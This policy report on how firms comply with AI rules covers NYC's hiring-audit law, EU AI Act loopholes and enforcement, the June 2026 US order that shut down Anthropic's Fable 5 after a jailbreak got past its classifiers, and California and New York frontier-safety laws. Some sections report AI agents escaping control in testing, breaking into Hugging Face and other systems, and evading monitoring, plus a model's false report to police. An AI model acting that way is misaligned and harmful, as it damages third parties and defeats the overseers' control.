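### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

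In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers could not say how many of the employers without a posted audit had broken the law.

The difficulty was the law's definition of the tools it covers, which includes only those whose output is used to "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. The city's rules define this narrowly. The employer must rely on the score alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it override a person's conclusion. The law lets employers judge whether they meet this test, and many could say that a recruiter considers the score along with everything else. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may have one that the law does not cover, or may be breaking the law. The researchers call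 this situation "null compliance".

Self-selection may also have affected the audits that did appear. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover its tool.

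A stricter definition would have removed the excuse, but it might not have changed much without better enforcement. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential breaches at the same companies. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three quarters of their calls about hiring tools were misdirected.

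Applicants can hardly complain about software they were never told about, so enforcement that relies on complaints works worst against employers that post nothing. The fines were also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. In the economic models, firms ignore a rule like this whether or not they understand it.

### Arguing oneself out of scope

The New York employers that classified their tools as merely advisory may have practised what lawyers call avoision, which means keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the AI Act for opportunities to do this, much as a security tester looks for holes in software.

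A company might try to escape the Act entirely, for example by putting a person between the software and the outcome and then arguing that the system does not act with any autonomy. If that person usually follows the software's advice, the risk to applicants or patients hardly changes. A company could also label commercial work as research, because the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Even a company that is plainly covered could try to reduce its duties. Software built to grade students is high-risk, but a company could offer the same ability as one of many uses of a general-purpose model, which has fewer duties.

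Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. Fines for the worst breaches reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Companies therefore have reason to escape the duties because of the cost, and to find a legal argument for doing so because of the fines. Avoision should appeal most to companies with good lawyers and a lot to lose, while a small firm that no regulator is likely to visit can ignore the duties.

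Besides withdrawing a product or quietly failing to comply, a company can argue that a rule does not cover it. The product then stays on sale, and if the argument is sound, the company breaks no law. An audit that counts missing documents will still record it as non-compliant, but a regulator that trusts the company's classification will not record it at all.

Yew and colleagues had little evidence of avoision under the AI Act because it was too new, so they relied on parallels from other fields. For example, instead of genetically modifying crops under European rules, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations, which gave them similar plants that the rules did not cover. Nobody has counted how many AI companies do something comparable, and a count would be difficult because the documents don't show whether a company classified its system honestly or conveniently.

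### Marks on AI-generated images

Companies had even more warning of the Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must add a mark that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Missing the Mark*, tested 50 widely used image generators well before the Act's marking and labelling duty applied. Only 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking, and 18 per cent put visible labels on deepfakes. None of the companies was breaking the Act at the time, so the figures show how much work remained.

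The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Repeating the 2025 test that autumn would therefore not have distinguished companies that were late from those that still had time. From December the same test can measure compliance, at least for image generators, because a researcher can generate an image and inspect the file without the company's help.

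Some organisations appear to be preparing. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on transparency by the end of July. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reported that Anthropic had explained how it would mark Claude's text. But signing a code is much easier than marking every image, and the companies least likely to mark their output have probably not signed it.

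Firms also objected to the scope of the labelling rules, telling Borak and Preiss (2026, *As EU's AI content labeling regime kicks in*) that routine AI material might get the same labels as real deception. Rightsholders worried more about whether the marks would be reliable. A company unsure whether a retouched product photograph needs a label may over-comply by labelling everything, and readers may then stop noticing the labels.

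### Waiting for the rules to settle

A company can also respond to an unclear rule by doing nothing until somebody explains it. This is not a breach if the duty has not yet begun, but it can easily become one.

The AI Act's high-risk category gave many companies a reason to wait, because a manager could read the rules carefully and still not know whether the heaviest duties applied. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, assessed 106 business AI systems under the draft law. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent not to be, and could not classify the other 40 per cent. Legislators later changed the text, so these shares may no longer hold.

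The Commission was supposed to publish guidance with practical examples in early February 2026, six months before the duties were due to begin. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported that it missed the deadline. By the summer it had only a draft, and the consultation closed on 23 July. According to Mondaq's *AI Round-Up August 2026* (2026), the final version should be ready by the end of the year, and classification will be difficult in areas including recruitment, credit, insurance and educational assessment.

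Companies did not know when the duties would start. Negotiators failed to agree on a postponement after 12 hours of talks on 28 April (The Jakarta Post, *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026) and reached a provisional deal on 7 May (Reuters, 2026). Finland had warned the other governments that adding new issues to the talks would make the law less predictable (Council of the EU, 2026).

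A company that ignored the high-risk rules until the postponement took effect in late July lost nothing and gained 16 more months to comply for most listed uses. A company that prepared on time spent money early, perhaps on a system that the final guidance will exclude. Managers who remember this may expect another delay and wait again before December 2027. If many do, legislators will again face an unprepared industry and the same arguments for delay, which could help bring about another postponement.

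A small company that waits for the official examples before preparing may be trying to avoid wasted work rather than hoping for another postponement. If so, it should start to prepare once the guidance is final, whereas a company hoping for more delay would not.

### Meta's open refusal

Meta openly refused to sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act. xAI also openly declined part of the code, signing the chapter on safety and security but not the one on transparency.

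Meta's refusal to sign the code broke no law, so it was milder than openly disobeying a duty, but it still gave the AI Office useful information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Meta has therefore drawn attention to how it complies without having signed, which it will have to explain.

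Meta's refusal to sign the code made little visible difference, at least to its training data summaries. It has published summaries for three of its Muse models, all graded C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Most of Anthropic's summaries have the same grades, although Anthropic signed the code. A company's public stance on a rule may be a poor predictor of what it does.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

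The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggested. Providers of the most powerful models got extra questions about systemic risk.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said these included companies that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions. So the AI Office started with the breaches that are easiest to prove. A company that ignores a request can expect another one, and then a fine for not answering.

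The number of summaries doubled between August and December. The requests may have contributed, but some of the new summaries are for models released in the autumn, and the researchers may have become better at finding the rest. OpenAI, for example, keeps its summaries on a general help page about the Act instead of with each model's documentation.

The harder cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing that summer. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission requested further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about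 reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. If they are right, a company could run a dangerous model for months without any obligations to the EU, as long as it had not released the model. The opposing argument is that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks, and that a test that breaks into a stranger's computers affects people outside the company. The companies' conduct is known but the law is in doubt, so if one of them challenged a decision in court, the ruling could settle the question for everyone.

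The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these duties by early December 2026. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that it faced criticism within the EU in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use every available measure, from evaluating models to removing them from the market and imposing fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and asked the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

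## The June 2026 US order and Anthropic's worldwide shutdown

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models. The company had a few hours to decide what to do, while most of the companies that left Europe or broke its rules had months or years. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

### From launch to shutdown

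Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests.

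Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on the night of 11 June that it had found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details.

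The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

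The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He could change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

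By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing and research.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

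Fable and Mythos share a model, so only the safeguards separate a public chatbot from a powerful hacking tool. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. On this view, even a minor jailbreak is worrying because it shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, and the next person to do so might get something worse.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, wrote that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global (2026)). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested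 Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic said that Amazon's technique had exposed only minor software flaws. It later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent every jailbreak, so it argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known about the release in advance and had not objected.

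Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration added little danger, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker might have found with more time. Anthropic had the new classifier ready in under three weeks, which supports the officials' view that the company could have fixed the problem. Both sides agree that the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that Anthropic left it running, but they disagree about how serious the problem was and how much the government explained.

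### Why Americans lost access too

The order was clear about whom it covered. A "foreign person" is an organisation incorporated abroad or any individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States because the deemed export rule treats giving them controlled technology as exporting it to their home countries.

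Geo-blocking, which American newspapers used to keep out European readers, would have failed because it detects location rather than nationality. A German student in Boston, for example, has an American internet address. Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. Business users are even harder to check, since Anthropic may know which company holds an account but not the nationality of each employee who uses it.

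The penalties made an improvised check dangerous. If Fable had 100 million foreign users and the check wrongly admitted one in a thousand, Anthropic would face 100,000 possible violations. Anthropic could hardly have ignored the order quietly either, because an official could test compliance by opening an account abroad.

The secrecy around the letter probably mattered less, because Anthropic had the text, including the legal provisions it cited, before Bloomberg made it public on 16 June. But the letter did not give details of the security concern, so Anthropic had little idea what the government might accept instead of a shutdown.

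The government may also have wanted a complete shutdown, even though the order's wording did not require one. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Amodei told Lutnick on a call that evening that the order meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

### Whether using a model is an export

The order was much less clear about what it barred Anthropic from doing. It restricted "export" and "transfer" of the models, and lawyers disagreed about whether those terms cover a person abroad typing a question and reading the answer.

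Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter cited a regulation about technology reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to require a licence on these grounds for every foreign person in the world.

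In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out three things the government might be trying to control. The model's weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees. Dangerous answers might count as controlled technology if someone needed them to build, say, software for cyberattacks. Controlling all use of the model is the hardest to justify, because the export control bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no underlying technology changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked this power.

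The government still had a case. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, points out that these controls have always covered intangible technology, and that an advanced AI model is the kind of civilian product with military uses that they exist to control. Access to a model may also give away some of its technology, since a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak, because under the existing rules giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

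In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members from both parties also asked whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency process that the law requires for controls on emerging technology. Kessler later said that is-informed letters did not need the review by other departments that licence applications get.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little reason to decide whether using a model is an export.

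### What Anthropic could have done instead

Anthropic could have kept both models running and argued that answering questions is not exporting. thezvi finds this reading of the law plausible but thinks acting on it would have been reckless, because the company would have risked criminal penalties and ended any chance of a quick settlement.

Anthropic had a better chance of keeping Mythos 5 running, because only a small group of known organisations used it and Anthropic could have asked each one to restrict access to US citizens and permanent residents. But some partners would probably have needed more than an evening to check which staff qualified, and the government had already asked Anthropic to take down both models.

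Over the following weeks, Anthropic could perhaps have restored Fable to American businesses that certified the status of their staff. Its account of that period covers testing Amazon's findings, training the classifier and talking to the government, but mentions no attempt to check nationality. The company may have expected negotiation to be quicker. Lutnick's letter of 26 June avoided the nationality problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees, but only the government could grant that exemption.

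Anthropic could also have paused Fable when officials first asked. thezvi considers the security case baseless but still thinks the company should have done this and argued afterwards. Fable's users would still have lost access, but the government might have left Mythos and Anthropic's foreign employees alone.

Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI had an easier task because it had not yet released the model, so it could start with a short list and had no existing users to sort by nationality.

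### Whether it was an over-withdrawal

Americans lost a product that the order appeared to let them keep using. But a shutdown is an over-withdrawal only if the company could also have met the rule's terms, and on the night of 12 June Anthropic could not identify its American users. On that reading of the order, the first days of the shutdown were therefore not an over-withdrawal. It is less clear whether the later days were, because by then Anthropic might have been able to check at least some business customers.

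But if the order, correctly read, did not cover ordinary use of the models, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving its customers, and the whole shutdown was an over-withdrawal. As with Lee Enterprises' newspapers, the clear-rule test gives different results depending on which clear rule is assumed. Anthropic would have kept serving its customers under an order that plainly covered only the weights, but would have shut down just as it did under one that plainly covered all use. Lutnick's reported reply to Amodei suggests that a clearer order would have covered all use.

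The models came back after the government lifted the controls and Anthropic changed its safeguards, but the government had not clarified what counts as an export. The return test is therefore inconclusive.

A short deadline can make a firm withdraw even when the rule is clear. Under a clear rule, the hypothetical testing company from the economic models stays in the market because the 20 units it must spend on testing are less than the 41 its market is worth. Suppose the same rule takes effect tonight and the company can do only 5 units of testing by then. It would spend 5 and still face the expected penalty of 50, so it leaves the market until it can finish testing.

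Ambiguity may still have prolonged the shutdown. The order applied "until further notice", and the House members had to ask Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift it. Anthropic had to learn the conditions for returning through negotiation, so it could not start meeting them at once.

### An unusual company

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after Amodei sought limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Rep. Liccardo's office. In August a federal judge struck down that designation and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The company had also recently filed to go public. A developer on better terms with officials might have received a quieter request, or felt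 safer asking for more time.

The shutdown shows that an order with clear coverage can lead a firm to withdraw a product from people the order does not cover. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens. It is also not enough to separate the effects of the short deadline, the penalties and the fear of a hostile government, because all three affected Anthropic that evening.

Other companies have learned from the episode. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to control access by nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users, but officials might then be quicker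 to issue such orders, since fewer Americans would complain.

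## Drafting safety rules for frontier AI

People disagreed about Anthropic's shutdown partly because they disagreed about how dangerous its models were. That question did not arise when local newspapers blocked European readers. Legislators write safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, partly to keep some of them off the market. Judging whether a company has withdrawn too much therefore also requires judging how risky its models are.

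Suppose delaying a model for a month costs its users €200 million, and the extra month of testing lowers the chance of a €50 billion disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The delay is worthwhile because it prevents €250 million of expected harm. But 99 times out of 100 the model would have done no harm if the company had released it at once, so critics would probably call the company overcautious.

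The definition of over-withdrawal still applies, but it is harder to use. If a rule requires the risk to be "acceptable", a lawyer can't say whether the rule allowed a model without knowing how dangerous the model was, and the company may not know that either.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company that keeps a model from the public can still use it for its own programming and research, so withdrawal may not remove the danger. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, so keeping that model off the market had not protected Hugging Face.

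The AI Act only partly covers companies' internal use of their own models. Its duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. In the preamble, legislators also exempted models that companies use purely for their own internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But they added that models with systemic risk, the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm, should always be subject to the relevant duties. The two statements are hard to reconcile for a powerful model that nobody outside the company can use.

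In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that narrowed the gap. It counts a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it provides to others. It also treats everything a company develops from the same large training run as one model. On that reading, a research version of a model already on sale in Europe could fall under the Act, while an unreleased model from a new training run would have a better claim to the research exclusion.

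Companies increasingly use AI to build AI, and the guidelines do not settle whether the rules cover a model used this way. A developer could argue that using an unreleased model to design its successor is research, and the Commission could answer that the model has become essential to making a product. Andrš sensibly concludes that companies cannot assume a model kept in-house is out of scope, but a company following this advice would still have to guess which duties apply.

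### The laws compared

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere.

| Text | Models covered | Some of the vaguest words | Who interprets them | Maximum fine | Safe harbour |
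|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 training operations; the Commission can add others | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | The AI Office, then the EU's courts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Technical standards, once they exist |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | The same models, if the company signs | Risks must be "acceptable" | The company, then the AI Office | None of its own | Signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act |
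| SB 53 | Above 10^26 training operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | "use it extensively internally" | The company, then the attorney general and the courts | $1 million per violation | Only narrow ones |
| RAISE | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | A new office in the state's financial regulator, then the courts | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No general one |

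Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must test them by state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The more specific Code of Practice names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and developers losing control of an AI system. It also sets deadlines, such as five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a model fails them, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, so the Code itself can require a withdrawal.

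SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their own safety framework and follow it, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including outside testing and the security of unreleased models, but the company decides what the approach is. For every new model, the company must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments.

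The version of RAISE that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, they replaced that ban with duties modelled on California's and cut the fines by 90%. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where strict bills failed and modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. New York's and California's laws still differ mainly in reporting. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

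### Disputes in 2026

In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the Code's four risks. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

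OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment of loss of control.

Vague law doesn't explain this dispute well, because OpenAI wrote the commitment itself. The law is less clear about the maximum penalty, which would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release and $12 million if it counted one for every missing tier. Other companies may also respond to the accusation by promising less. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", so a cautious lawyer would advise removing any commitment that an outsider could check. SB 53 makes that slightly awkward, because a company has to publish and justify any material change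 within 30 days.

The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A lawyer could argue that the attack met this last test, though the wording leaves plenty of room to disagree. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

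California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November, after an investigation that included a subpoena in late September. He brought the case under two much older and broader laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers or seriously disturbs a community.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that the company misled customers by promising strict controls while breaking its own policies. OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the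 state accuses it of refusing to give full details. The state wants penalties and an order to stop such testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a company spokesman's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that he said every major laboratory has found.

If the state wins, SB 53's precise definitions will have given companies less certainty than they seemed to, because an incident that falls outside SB 53 can still be unlawful under a more general law. That may be fair to the public, but until a court applies the words "unfair" and "nuisance", a developer will learn little from them about how securely it must test a model.

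Four days earlier, four non-profit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that there is a roughly 25 per cent chance AI goes very badly. It also lists incidents that hardly fit SB 53's categories, such as an Anthropic model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. Companies may respond to suits like this by warning the public less. SB 53 protects reasonable, good-faith statements about risk, but only from its own ban on misleading claims.

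### Numerical thresholds

A company can tell before training whether it will exceed a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it can't look up what "adequate" means. SB 53 treats this kind of advance certainty as a goal. Every year from 2027, the state's technology department must advise legislators on updating the law's definitions, and consider whether developers can tell beforehand that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. appliedAI had trouble classifying business systems under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which shows how much less certain rules based on descriptions of uses can be.

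Computing power is only a rough measure of danger. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of the larger model's ability with far less computing. SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and other changes to a model, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one training run into two. But it does not clearly count the computing that another model used to write the training data. The EU reduces this problem by letting the Commission classify models below its threshold as posing systemic risk, and it lets providers argue that a model above the threshold does not. Both provisions make it less certain which models the rules cover.

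A clear threshold can also be set at the wrong level. Lawyers could easily apply the billion-dollar test in SB 53, the state's new safety law, to the Hugging Face attack, but under that test the year's best-known AI accident did not have to be reported. A lower threshold would have required a report of the attack, but also of many trivial incidents.

### Safe harbours and codes

A safe harbour for 20 units of testing would have the same effect on the hypothetical testing company as a clear rule. European evidence on cookie banners also suggests that many companies will adopt a ready-made solution, whether it is good or bad.

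A drawback of a code of practice is that it tends to approve what companies already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the Code's safety chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, it found relevant statements from at least five companies. This is good evidence that the measures were practical, but the study did not test whether companies carried them out. A safe harbour based on such statements could reward companies that comply only on paper.

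SB 53 drafts its narrow safe harbours in two ways. A developer that puts the required information in a model's ordinary documentation counts as having published its report, which saves paperwork but gives no other protection. For incident reports, the state may approve an equivalent federal rule, which a company can then choose to follow instead. A company that chooses the federal rule and breaks it also breaks SB 53. The second design seems better because it ties protection to what the company does.

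### Guidance before duties begin

The EU published the final Code on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties on general-purpose models began. A company can't redesign its safety testing in that time. The Commission allowed more time for another duty under the Act, assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, which begins in December 2027. Uuk reported that the Commission published a draft form for these assessments in November 2026 and invited organisations to try it out.

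The American publishers waited a long time for guidance on the GDPR, which is a reason to issue guidance early. But French websites changed little in response to the guidance on cookies until the fines came, so guidance seems to help mainly the companies that already want to comply.

Waiting for guidance also leaves dangerous models without rules. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations only in September 2026, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill. But regulators who write guidance early may address the wrong danger. Drafters in 2024 would have had little reason to describe hundreds of AI agents cooperating to attack another company.

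### Notice periods

Firms had about three months' notice of SB 53, compared with two years for the GDPR. A longer notice period should reduce temporary closures by firms that start late, but it helps less if firms don't know what they need to build. Muchmore distinguishes doubt about what the law will require in future from doubt about how the present law applies, and a delay can replace one with the other.

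A company could develop and retire several models in the two years before a law takes effect. OpenAI released two major models between July and September 2026 alone. Legislators could give long notice for duties that need new staff and systems, and short notice for duties that take little preparation, such as reporting an attack.

Emergency orders need different treatment, because months of notice would defeat their purpose. An agency could still publish in advance what such an order may require and what a company must do to have it lifted. Anthropic did not know either of these things when it shut down its models in June. The AI Act's step-by-step enforcement, which can start with a request for documents, gives a company some warning, but it could be too slow to stop a model that is already attacking somebody.

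### Advance rulings

Regulators can also answer companies' questions before they act, as tax authorities often do. If the testing company that leaves a market worth 41 units at a standard deviation of 15 could ask first, about nine times out of ten it would learn that it could afford the requirement, and it would stay. The answer would be worth up to about 21 units to the company, roughly half the value of the market.

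Baker and Raskolnikov's model also suggests that vagueness drives away fewer firms when they can seek permission first. But a ruling helps only if the government follows it. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic despite earlier advice from its own bureau about cloud software.

The United States has a weaker arrangement for frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from five large developers before release, and an executive order in June created a voluntary scheme for early access, according to CSIS. Officials learn a lot from these tests, but the developers get no promise that release is lawful.

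Issuing binding rulings would take scarce experts away from inspections, and a regulator that had approved a model might be slow to admit a mistake. Each ruling would have to cover a particular version of the model and expire if new abilities were discovered. Companies would want rulings kept secret, but their competitors would learn what the law means only if the regulator published at least a summary.

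### Raising penalties as the law becomes clearer

When a duty is very vague, a higher fine can drive companies out, as in the example of the doubled fine. A legislature could therefore set large fines for plain breaches, such as publishing no framework at all, and smaller fines for falling short of an "adequate" standard until regulators have explained what it requires. The AI Act instead sets one ceiling for all the duties of general-purpose model providers, though the Commission can choose a smaller fine in each case.

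California lowered its penalty instead of introducing it in stages. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. The EU's maximum is at least €15 million. A $1 million fine is very unlikely to drive a company out of California, but it may not persuade one to spend $5 million on testing.

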